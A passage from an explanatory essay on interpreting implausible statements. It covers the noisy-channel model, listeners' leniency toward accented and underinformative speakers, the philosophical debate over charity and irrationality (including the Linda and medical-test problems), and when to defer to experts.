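The quay example used invented figures, but psychologists have measured how often people reinterpret implausible sentences and what makes them do it more. Much of this work uses the noisy-channel model, in which a listener infers the sentence a speaker intended from a perceived one that errors may have altered. The name comes from information theory, where a channel is whatever carries a message and noise is whatever corrupts it, such as a slip of the tongue, a misprint or a loud room.

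### The noisy-channel model

Read literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that a candle received a daughter. Many people take it to mean that the daughter received a candle, as if the speaker had left out the word "to". In the model, they repair the sentence by weighing everything the speaker might have intended to say:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

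The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intended) is the prior probability that somebody would want to say the intended sentence, which is higher for sensible meanings and common grammatical constructions. P(intended → perceived) is the probability that errors by the speaker or the listener would turn that sentence into the perceived one. The formula is Bayes' rule again, applied to sentences instead of a speaker's competence.

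Suppose, again with invented figures, that people want to say a mother gave a candle to her daughter 1,000 times as often as they want to say she gave her daughter to a candle. Suppose also that a speaker drops "to" once in 2,000 sentences. The sensible reading then scores 1,000 × 1/2,000, or 0.5, and the literal reading scores about 1 because it requires no error. The sensible reading therefore has a probability of one in three. If the speaker drops "to" once in 200 sentences, the sensible reading scores 5 and its probability rises to five in six.

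### Foreign accents

Listeners expect more grammatical errors from people who speak with a foreign accent, so by this reasoning they should repair such speakers' sentences more often. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*. Two speakers each recorded implausible sentences with and without a strong accent, which was Israeli for one speaker and Hindi for the other. After each sentence, American listeners answered a question such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" based on what they thought the speaker intended. The researchers analysed answers from 840 people in three experiments, then repeated all three with 807 others, adding some plausible sentences by the same speakers.

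The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the sensible reading, averaged over the two speakers.

| Sentence | Error to suppose | Accent | No accent | Accent (repeat) | No accent (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | "to" missing | 63 | 43 | 56 | 48 |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | "to" added | 40 | 23 | 39 | 28 |
| The businessman benefited the tax law. | "from" missing | 41 | 25 | 41 | 31 |
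| The tax law benefited from the businessman. | "from" added | 26 | 12 | 21 | 14 |
| The ball kicked the girl. | two words missing | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The girl was kicked by the ball. | two words added | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

When one small word would fix a sentence, listeners were more likely to make the repair if the speaker had an accent, by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points in the first experiments and 7 to 11 in the repeat. They were also more likely to assume that a speaker had dropped a word than added one. The accent made no reliable difference to the last two sentences, which need two changes. In the invented example, a speaker who drops one word in 200 sentences would drop two particular words in only one of 40,000, and the sensible reading would have a probability below 3%.

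The difference in repairs is far too large to have come from listeners failing to make out the accented words and guessing something sensible. The researchers asked 480 other people to write down exactly what they heard. For most kinds of sentence, these people added or dropped the crucial small word less than 2% of the time. The rate was highest for sentences like the first in the table, at 3.4% without an accent and 5.9% with one.

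An instructor's accent can affect how people interpret what they read. Gibson and colleagues describe a 1994 German experiment in which either a native German speaker or an English speaker with an accent gave participants instructions. The participants then read German sentences whose word endings showed that the object came first. Those instructed by the English speaker more often ignored the endings and took the first noun as the subject, as it usually is. They apparently concluded that a foreigner was unlikely to have meant the rarer construction.

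According to FORRT's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, Chen and colleagues (2026) replicated the finding that listeners are lenient toward second-language speakers and extended it to speakers with language disorders. The model predicts this if leniency depends on how many errors listeners expect, whatever the reason for the errors.

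Lenient listeners can miss a speaker's ignorance. Gibson and colleagues imagine a cocktail party guest who wants to seem knowledgeable about a topic he is unsure of. If he says something wrong in a foreign accent, his listeners are more likely to assume he meant a similar sentence that is right, and so credit him with knowledge he lacks.

### Which errors listeners correct

Listeners can come to expect errors even without hearing an accent. Ryskin and colleagues had 40 healthy adults read implausible sentences. Half of them also read sentences containing mistakes, such as "in the time of nick" for "in the nick of time", and this group repaired more of the implausible sentences. The researchers could not establish whether people with aphasia adjust in the same way.

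People's expectations about errors are also fairly accurate. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people (99 in the first of two correction studies) to correct sentences like "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant "gifts" or "is". In "The rug under the chairs are handmade", one rug is much more likely than several, so "are" is probably the mistake. Speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun, and the participants' corrections reflected this, as well as how likely each meaning was. Someone looking for the smallest correction would instead tend to change the noun, because adding an "s" is a smaller change than replacing "are" with "is".

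In German, researchers can vary how likely a sentence's meaning is separately from how common its grammatical construction is. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, gave people sentences such as "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" ("The bone has eaten the dachshund"), which puts the object first. Swapping "den" and "der" makes the sentence mean that the dachshund has eaten the bone. It also puts the subject first, an order about seven times as common in a large collection of German text. Readers often understood such sentences in the sensible way. They rarely did so when the implausible sentence already had its subject first, since the same swap would then produce the less common order.

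How people treat implausible sentences also depends on the task. When Bader and Meng asked people to correct such sentences instead of answering questions about them, people often swapped the nouns, a repair they had seemed not to consider when answering questions. Bader and Meng propose that people assign implausible sentences a different prior in each task. Someone asked to correct a sentence already knows that something is wrong with it. A listener in conversation usually has to decide that for herself, so studies of explicit correction probably overstate how freely people reinterpret each other.

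### Speakers who say too little

A true statement can also seem odd because it leaves something out. "Some people have noses with two nostrils" is literally true, but a listener would expect "all" or "nearly all". Fairchild and Papafragou, in *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers* (2018), asked 114 people to rate how much sense written sentences like this made, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants believed that the speaker was either Emma, who had a strong Boston accent, or Yuqi, who had a strong Chinese one. The average rating was 2.85 for Emma and 3.02 for Yuqi.

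A second experiment, with 180 people, added Peiyao, who had also moved from China but had no Chinese accent. The averages were 2.66 for Emma, 2.73 for Peiyao and 2.86 for Yuqi. The differences are small, but they suggest that readers were making allowances for a speaker's poor English rather than for Chinese origin.

Readers did not extend this leniency to false sentences, such as "All women are doctors who went to medical school", which they rated equally badly whoever said them. A reader who thought that Yuqi confused "some" with "all" could have taken "all" to mean "some" here as easily as in the sentence about nostrils. Sixty other people had rated Emma and Yuqi as equally knowledgeable about the topics in the underinformative sentences, so readers had no reason to think Yuqi was less informed.

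Listeners may think that a speaker who leaves something out was unable or unwilling to say more. Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou, in *Pragmatics and social meaning* (2020), told 126 people about a woman whose friend asks for a snack. She looks in a refrigerator containing bananas, apples and pears and says, "There are bananas and apples." Participants were asked why she didn't mention the pears. When she was a native speaker, 60% thought she was unwilling to, perhaps because she wanted them herself, compared with 24% when she was a non-native speaker.

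The difference came almost entirely from doubts about the non-native speaker's English. Participants suggested that she didn't know the word, or had some similar difficulty, in 41% of cases, against 8% for the native speaker. They were about equally likely to think that either woman had overlooked, forgotten or misidentified the pears (35% and 32%).

These explanations affect whether people go back to a speaker for information. Fairchild and colleagues had 400 people read about an inventor at a science fair who described a noodle-making gadget, then choose who should teach them about another invention. When the inventor had mentioned only one of the gadget's three features, 57% chose her again if she was a non-native speaker, but only 30% did if she was a native speaker. When she had described the gadget fully, about three-quarters chose her again in both cases. Participants rated the native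 and non-native speakers who left out features as equally unhelpful, so the difference in their choices apparently came from why they thought she had left them out.

When the inventor was a non-native speaker, the other available teacher was too, so participants may have thought that switching would not help. In a further experiment, Fairchild and colleagues therefore asked 457 people only how likely they would be to visit the same inventor's display again. On a scale from 0 to 5, the uninformative non-native speaker scored 2.34 and the native speaker 1.84.

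Listeners make less allowance for a speaker who stands to gain from an omission. In *Listeners evaluate native and non-native speakers differently*, Ip and Papafragou (2021) played 576 people a story in which a woman telephones the owner of a burgled mansion. She turns towards a crate of apples and a pile of cash and says only, "Oh! They left some apples." Among those who heard a native speaker, 85% thought she was hiding the money, compared with 75% for a speaker with a foreign accent and 54% for one who also made grammatical errors. In *The social benefits of being a non-native speaker*, also by Ip and Papafragou, the woman fails to mention pineapples instead of cash. Even when she was a native speaker, only 15% of listeners thought she was unwilling to mention them.

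Omitting the money lowered the woman's trustworthiness ratings in all three versions, but least when she made grammatical errors. It lowered her competence ratings by the same amount in every version. Listeners found the woman who made errors hardest to understand but did not think her less competent than the native speaker.

Accents did lower credibility in a study by Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar. Fairchild and Papafragou report that people in the study thought little-known statements such as "Ants don't sleep" less likely to be true when they came from someone with a thick foreign accent. A speaker's accent may therefore help her when a small correction would make an implausible sentence plausible, but count against her when she says something surprising in a grammatical sentence.

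### A direct test of the principle

Madsen and colleagues believe that their 2024 experiments were the first empirical test of the principle of charity. The researchers discussed above did not set out to test it under that name. Madsen and colleagues started from one of the versions that Thagard and Nisbett distinguished, under which people should not judge others irrational without an empirically justified account of what those others are doing when they break the rules of good reasoning.

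Their first study, with 232 participants, was the one in which people's own opinions of an argument matched another group's views of how convinced someone else should be. Participants judged claims by doctors and musicians, as well as six arguments of kinds that textbooks call fallacies, such as slippery slopes. The researchers calculated that the answers about these six arguments were about 27 times as probable if the two groups judged alike as if they did not. They describe their test as one for paired answers, but the two groups were made up of different people, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

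In the second study, 100 British people rated the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. They also guessed how a staunch supporter of each man would rate him. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave Sunak 0.31 for expertise and thought a supporter would give him 0.77. After hearing that he backed a new economic policy, they gave the policy an average rating of 0.51 and expected a supporter to give it 0.81. A Bayesian model that used their earlier ratings of Sunak predicted 0.47 and 0.72. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people expect others to reason as they do, but from different starting opinions.

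Both results fit that conclusion but support it less strongly than they appear to. Participants in the first study said how convinced another person *should* be, so someone who thinks most people are gullible could give the same answer as someone who thinks them sensible. In the second study, a participant who believed that Sunak's supporters would approve of anything he proposed would also have expected them to like the policy.

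Neither study tests what happens when charity conflicts with evidence of incompetence. In the dialogues, the people whose reasoning participants judged said nothing strange and had no record of mistakes, and participants never had to choose between reinterpreting a statement and accepting that the speaker was wrong.

### Doubts about what the speaker knows

In the experiments on accents and omissions, people were more willing to repair or excuse a sentence when they doubted the speaker's linguistic competence. Under the noisy-channel model, poor English makes it more likely that the words came out wrong. Doubts about the speaker's knowledge of the subject should have the opposite effect, because an ignorant speaker is more likely to mean something false. If the fluent speaker in the invented example meant absurd things about mothers and candles ten times as often as other people do, the probability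 of the sensible reading would fall from one in three to about one in twenty.

Bader and Meng found that readers repaired object-first sentences more often when few of the sentences in the experiment were implausible. Readers who see many implausible sentences may start to accept that the writer means them. But this is only indirect evidence of how people interpret a speaker who is ignorant of a subject, because the readers saw a list of sentences in a laboratory.

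A study of brain responses suggests that listeners expect bad grammar from foreign speakers but not nonsense. Adriana Hanulíková and colleagues, whose work Fairchild and Papafragou describe, played Dutch listeners sentences containing a nonsensical word, such as one about putting a thick "evening" on the bed because the night was cold. The nonsensical word produced its usual brain response whether or not the speaker had a foreign accent. Grammatical errors produced their usual response only when the speaker was native. Later studies have produced conflicting results about whether an accent strengthens or weakens the response to nonsense.

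Listeners usually take "Some of my dogs bark" to imply that not all of them do, since the owner would otherwise have said "all". According to *Flexible Expectations of Speaker Informativeness Shape Pragmatic Inference*, by Fairchild and Papafragou, people are less likely to draw this conclusion when the speaker doesn't know the whole situation.

In *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013), Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller gave participants stories in which someone receives three letters and reports that some of them contain cheques. If she had opened all three, participants tended to conclude that at least one had no cheque. If she had opened only some of them, participants were much less inclined to conclude this, because she couldn't have known whether all three contained cheques. They moved towards the literal reading, on which "some" means at least one and possibly all.

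The woman with the letters was ignorant but said nothing false, so nobody had to decide whether to correct her. None of these experiments presented the same implausible statement from fluent speakers who differed only in what they knew about the subject. A researcher could have participants hear "Look at that handsome yawl" from either a harbourmaster or a tourist, then ask them what kind of boat they think it is and whether they would trust the speaker to identify the next one.

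## Wrong answers in reasoning tests: error or different reading

Psychologists have asked thousands of people short questions about logic and probability, and on some of them most people give the wrong answer. A wrong answer raises much the same problem as a strange remark in conversation, because the person may have reasoned badly or may have understood the question differently from the psychologist who wrote it. By the late 1970s many psychologists had concluded that people reason badly in predictable ways. Some philosophers replied that no experiment could establish this.

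### Cohen's argument

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, an article from 1981 that a 2008 collection reprinted, argued that we must credit ordinary people with a basic competence in reasoning. He noted that the students who fail these tests are the same people who go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. The main argument, which Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out before attacking it, goes roughly like this:

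1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on intuitions, meaning people's untaught inclinations to judge particular inferences good or bad.
2. The theorist looks for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions and tolerates a few exceptions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe the ability behind people's judgements about reasoning must start from the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way.
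4. The two theories will therefore be identical, so ordinary people's underlying ability can't fall short of the standard.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he attributed them to lapses of attention, limits of memory and other interference. Linguists give a similar explanation when a native speaker who knows the grammar garbles a sentence. Cohen also argued that some experiments create illusions, some test education, and in others the experimenter has applied the wrong standard. The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) printed his article with 29 commentaries, several by psychologists whose experiments he had criticized.

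Stich's main objection is that people may differ in their underlying ability to reason, as they do in the languages they speak. No one needs to decide whether French or Korean grammar is correct, but a theory of good reasoning has to say which reasoning is correct. If each person's own habits set the standard, any habitual inference is fine, however stupid. If the majority sets it, most people reason well by definition, even where they ignore a basic statistical fact, such as that extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Stich thinks that, in practice, people who criticize reasoning defer to experts.

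Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, add that methods of inference have improved in the last four hundred years, while English grammar has not. Statisticians now use rules that nobody knew in 1600, and people who learn these rules often abandon their first intuitions. Students without statistical training differ widely in how well they handle everyday problems involving chance, and training makes them better. The weak point in Cohen's argument is therefore the third step. A theory of good reasoning can draw on what people come to accept after instruction, but a description of ordinary ability must also cover people who never had any.

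### Five levels of charity

Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five rules, from the mildest to the most severe, that someone interpreting other people might follow:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour, in advance, the interpretation that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they break the rules of good reasoning.
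4. Judge people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge people irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett defend the third level of charity, which Madsen and colleagues later tested, because they consider the first two too weak to be useful. Under the third, a critic who says an answer is wrong must also find out how the person arrived at it. They apply the rule to the German philosopher Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. They argue that a translator should let the contradiction stand, because we know Hegel wrote it in the belief that Zeno's ancient paradoxes had shown motion to be contradictory.

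Thagard and Nisbett object to levels four and five partly because those levels hide discoveries. When people bet badly in experiments, defenders of their rationality sometimes suggest that they were playing for amusement or self-esteem. That may be true, but no one should have to accept it without evidence. A theorist who must always find such an excuse will have a more complicated theory than one who admits that people use simple methods that sometimes fail.

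Strong charity also leaves teachers nothing to correct, because it treats people's reasoning as always sound, whereas Thagard and Nisbett want every citizen to learn some logic and statistics. It can even make people less kind to each other, since a person who assumes that everyone reasons perfectly will tend to explain disagreement by selfishness or bad faith, which is a harsher charge than a mistake. Thagard and Nisbett answer the worry that it is elitist to judge people's reasoning by saying that political rights don't depend on how well people reason, any more than on how tall they are.

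These last points concern the effects of believing in strong charity, so they can't show that it is false. The third level is incomplete because it sets no standard for how good the critic's account must be, and anyone can attach the name of a bias to an answer they dislike. To apply the rule, we need a way to tell bad reasoning from a different reading of the question.

Psychologists can test a charitable reading of a wrong answer. If people go wrong only because they take some word in an unintended sense, the error should vanish when the experimenter changes the wording to exclude that sense. If many people still give the wrong answer, the unintended sense can't have been the whole explanation.

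### Linda the bank teller

The best-known test case comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable:

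- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

The second option was the choice of 85%. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five out of a hundred women like Linda work as bank tellers, then at most five are feminist bank tellers. In general, the probability that two things are both true is never higher than the probability of either one. This is the conjunction rule:

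P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman explained the answers by proposing that people judge how well Linda resembles each description, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. One group ranked a longer list of statements about her by probability, and another ranked them by resemblance. The two groups' average rankings matched almost exactly (a correlation of 0.98). Thagard and Nisbett's third level requires this kind of account.

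In one of two charitable readings that critics have proposed, people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism. The popular answer would then be correct if more than half of the bank tellers with Linda's background were active feminists. Jason Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even those who demonstrated as students. That is a guess, and a participant could reasonably disagree with it.

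Several researchers tried to block this reading by changing the wording. The table shows the percentage of people who broke the conjunction rule with the original and new wordings. The first row comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who used the same rating scale for both wordings. The other rows come from the review in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999).

| New wording for the bank teller option | Original | New |
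|---|---|---|
| "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 82 | 57 |
| "regardless of whether or not she is also active in the feminist movement" | 77 | 56 |
| "who may or may not be active in the feminist movement", predicting ten years ahead | 75 | 21 |
| Unchanged, but with a separate option for a bank teller who is not a feminist | 80 | 77 |

The results vary, but in most of these experiments more than half of the participants gave the wrong answer. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also describe a study by Dulany and Hilton, who asked people afterwards how they had understood "bank teller". Of 61 participants, 32 had broken the rule, and half of those said they had read the option as implying something about Linda's feminism. By that count, 26% of all participants broke the rule without such a reading. The true figure may be higher, because people who had just given a doubtful answer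 had a reason to report the reading that made it right.

Seeing "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" invites people to read the first as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave each person a list with only one of the two options. On average, people still rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable, so that reading can't explain the whole effect.

### What "probable" means

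The other charitable reading concerns the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that dictionaries list "plausible" and "credible" among its everyday senses. They asked 18 students in Munich to explain the German word for "probability", as used in the Linda problem, to someone who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations they collected were mathematical. Most of the others were words like "possibility" or "conceivability". Twelve of the 15 students who had broken the conjunction rule gave no mathematical explanation.

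One explanation for answers that break the conjunction rule in the Linda problem uses the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. Under the conjunction rule, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because she is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller, whatever she is like. A reader who assumes the psychologist included the description for a reason will look for a sense of "probable" in which it matters.

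To test this, they asked about numbers instead of probability. Participants read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 people broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, 67% broke it. So the word makes a difference. The kind of answer does too, as the share of people who break the rule is about 30 percentage points lower when they estimate a probability than when they rank the options.

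Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 people which statement about Linda they would rather bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the statement that she is a feminist bank teller, though that bet can never win when the bet on her being a bank teller loses. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that small payments for correct answers lowered the error rate significantly, and that letting people consult each other lowered it further.

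Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson (2004) tried to rule out the "not" reading in a different problem. They asked people which description of a Scandinavian chosen at random was most probable: the person has blond hair, has blond hair and blue eyes, or has blond hair and does not have blue eyes. The third option leaves little reason to read the first as excluding blue eyes, but many people still chose blond hair and blue eyes.

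### Who still gets it wrong

Training helps, but only when the comparison is easy to see. Among 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% broke the conjunction rule when Tversky and Kahneman asked them to rate the probability of the two statements about Linda. When the same statements appeared in a list of eight, even doctoral students in decision science broke it 85% of the time, about as often as undergraduates with no training.

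Even in their own field, doctors judged a combination of symptoms more likely than one of those symptoms alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. In one problem, the patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung, for whom shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis very unusual. On average across five such problems, 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

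The researchers had tried to rule out one charitable reading, that the doctors took "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and no other symptom. The instructions reminded the doctors that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. The researchers also asked 62 of the doctors afterwards what they had assumed, and 60 said that they had taken each symptom to be one among others. This rebuts that reading, but it doesn't show what the doctors meant by "probability".

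Tversky and Kahneman proposed a way to tell a fallacy from a misunderstanding. People who misread a question usually say so when someone explains it, and insist that they knew the right answer all along. People who committed a fallacy admit that they made a real mistake, would probably have made it again, and should have known better. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

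In an earlier study by Tversky and Kahneman, most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. They later conceded that people might use "teacher" to mean someone who teaches in a classroom, just as people often use "animal" in a sense that excludes insects. Tversky and Kahneman therefore could not tell whether the answer was an error.

*A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* (Dawes, 2000) takes a position between the two sides. People are much better at recognizing a sound conclusion than at producing one, and Dawes suggests that they often go wrong because they consider only part of a problem. The dismayed doctors fit this description. Cohen could cite them as evidence of an underlying ability, and Thagard and Nisbett could reply that the doctors couldn't use that ability until somebody pointed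 out the mistake.

### The medical test question

In 1978 Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys published the answers that 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School gave to this question: A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive, and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

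Suppose that 1,000 people take the test. One of them has the disease, and we can assume that the test detects it. Of the 999 healthy people, 5% test positive, which is about 50. So there are about 51 positive results, and only one comes from a sick person. The chance is about 2%. By Bayes' rule:

(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The question leaves out how often the test misses the disease, but if it misses any cases, the chance is even lower. Only 11 of the 60 answered 2%. Twenty-seven gave the most common answer, 95%, and the average answer was 56%. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked 61 people at a hospital in the Boston area almost the same question. Fourteen were right, and 27 said 95%.

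Cohen defended people who ignore how common a disease is when they answer questions of this kind. His example is a patient whose symptoms show that he has either disease A or disease B. For demographic reasons, A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for each disease reports B. Out of 100 patients in this position, 95 have A, and the test wrongly reports B for 19 of them. Five have B, and the test correctly reports B for 4 of them. The standard calculation gives a probability of 19/23, or about 83%, that the patient has A. Cohen argued that the patient should still take the treatment for B, because the patient cares about his own case, and a disease's frequency in a population is a good prior for one person only if that person is typical of the population in the relevant ways.

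Cohen is right that a listener, or a doctor, has to choose a suitable prior. If the patient comes from a group in which the two diseases are equally common, the chance that he has B is 80%. But if nothing is known to set him apart from the other 99 patients, he will be wrong 19 times out of 23 if he trusts the test when it indicates B. In the Harvard question, nothing was known about the person's symptoms. To reach 95% by Bayes' rule, a doctor would have to think the person had a 49% chance of being ill before the test. That might be sensible for a patient who comes in with suspicious symptoms, as many do, so it may help to explain the error, but the answer is still wrong.

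The answer 95% is correct on a simpler reading. A "false positive rate of 5%" means that 5% of healthy people test positive, but someone who took it to mean that 5% of positive results are false would conclude that the other 95% are true.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1996) reworded the problem to remove all these excuses. They told students that the test always detects the disease, that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, and that a lottery had picked 1,000 Americans to take it. They then asked how many of those who tested positive would have the disease. Of the students they tested at Stanford, 12% answered correctly with the original wording and 76% with the new wording.

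### When clearer wording is also easier

The new version also made the arithmetic easier, because it gave students numbers of people to compare instead of percentages to combine. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves say that these counts, which they call natural frequencies, reduce the number of steps in the calculation. A student who understood the original question but didn't know how to answer it would also do better on the new one, so the improvement doesn't show that most of the students who got the original question wrong had misread it.

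Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect when they asked about a health survey of men. They asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of respondents made it higher. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. "What percentage" is hardly ambiguous, so respondents probably improved because they pictured the men, not because they understood the words differently.

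Stich describes a reasoning puzzle that people solve far more often when it is reworded. Participants see four envelopes and say which ones they must turn over to check a rule. When the rule is that an envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, very few choose correctly. On an equivalent version with circles, 5 out of 128 university students chose correctly. When the rule is that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp on it, 22 out of 24 did. Even so, Stich says that people who fail the abstract version clearly understand what the question asks, and many keep defending their answers after seeing evidence that they are wrong.

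If people still make an error when the wording is clear, that is strong evidence against the charitable reading. An error that disappears supports the charitable reading only if the new wording didn't also make the problem easier in some other way. The best tests therefore change one thing at a time, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer did when they kept the 200 women and changed only the question. Researchers can also ask people how they understood the words, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer did, as well as Dulany and Hilton, though people's memories of this are imperfect evidence.

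Clearer questions helped doctors less than they helped the Stanford students. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors several diagnostic problems, some in percentages and some in natural frequencies. The doctors solved 10% of the problems in percentages and 46% of those in natural frequencies, so more than half of their answers were wrong even in the easier form.

A doctor who takes "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false may reason correctly from that wrong definition, but the mistake may still make him a worse doctor. A literature student who makes it has only misunderstood a technical term, whereas the doctor, using a test with a 5% false positive rate, will tell about fifty healthy people in every thousand screened that they are almost certainly ill.

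## The case for reading experts charitably

The doctors who answered 95% to the medical test question were wrong about the kind of test they use at work. The mistake is striking partly because experts seldom go wrong on the basics of their own subject. Many people therefore think that a listener who hears an expert say something plainly false should first suspect her own understanding. The argument runs:

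1. Experts are rarely wrong about basic matters in their field.
2. Lay listeners often misunderstand experts. They read technical words in their everyday senses, miss qualifications that the expert took for granted, or know the expert's view only from a simplified summary.
3. So when an expert seems to say something plainly false, the listener has probably misunderstood.

This applies Quine's comparison of silliness with bad translation to experts. The argument works even if listeners rarely misunderstand, as long as they do so more often than experts get the basics wrong.

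Suppose a geneticist says that height is highly heritable. Heritability is a technical term for the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Where nearly everyone eats well, food accounts for little of the variation in height, so heritability is high, though a famine would still stunt the whole population. A listener who doesn't know the technical meaning may think the geneticist is saying that food makes little difference to height, when both would agree that badly fed children grow up short.

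People who discuss deference on internet forums use a version of this argument to decide which of two experts to believe. Suppose a friend who is doing a doctorate in climate science contradicts a reader's memory of a famous professor's book. The professor is less likely than the friend to be wrong about the climate, but the reader may well have misunderstood the book. Unlike the book, her friend can answer questions until she is sure they understand each other, so she should usually let her friend correct her. This is good advice about what the professor meant, but it doesn't help her if the friend and the professor really disagree.

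Philosophers who write about expertise offer some support for the first premise. Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, holds that an expert has many true beliefs about a subject, understands it deeply and can form justified opinions on it without relying entirely on other people's word. This makes the premise nearly true by definition, and the difficulty is telling who the experts are. Laypeople can't test a chemist's understanding, so Fileva advises them to go by training, employment and recognition from other experts.

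She also distinguishes expert knowledge from expert opinion. Chemists agree that a benzene molecule has six carbon atoms in a ring, and their agreement gives everyone else good reason to think they know it. When experts disagree, at most one of the competing views is right, and a layperson who can't tell which should treat each as opinion at best. The first premise is therefore safest when nearly all of the expert's colleagues would agree with her.

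### Whose field is it?

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested this and concluded that the vitamin did neither, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

Pauling meant his claims about vitamin C literally. A charitable listener might have reasoned that a great chemist could not be so wrong about a simple molecule and must have meant something more modest, perhaps that vitamin C helps people who get too little of it. But Pauling was an expert on molecules, not on treating patients.

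Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. He defines experts in a field as people who have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He treats a field as a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, so a professor's department is only a rough guide to her expertise.

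Some questions span several fields. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Someone who knows the fossils thoroughly may still be a novice about the oceans, and may not notice when she moves from one to the other. In April 2020, Fileva made a similar point about lockdowns. Epidemiologists know how a disease spreads, but whether to impose a lockdown also depends on its effects on the economy and on lonely people's mental health, and on how much each of these matters. A listener can give the epidemiologist more credit for the forecast of infections than for the conclusion about what to do.

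Experts who know that they are trespassing may still think themselves justified, and Ballantyne examines three reasons they might give:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is sometimes true, and he dismisses astrology on these grounds. But outsiders find it easy to call a field worthless and hard to judge whether it is.
- Their own evidence settles the question. If so, they should be able to explain why everybody else is still arguing.
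- Their skills carry over. Ballantyne suggests that this is what the biologist Richard Dawkins believes when he writes about God and doubts that philosophers of religion have any expertise that scientists lack.

Skills sometimes carry over. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. But shooting at the two depths was almost the same task, while biology and the philosophy of religion are very different fields. And an expert whose skills carry over still lacks the other field's evidence.

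Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers, experts who make judgments outside their own field, can defend themselves by pointing to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But a justified trespasser, they add, must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the existing debates very seriously. A listener can therefore treat an economist who talks about epidemics as more credible if he can say what epidemiologists think and why he disagrees.

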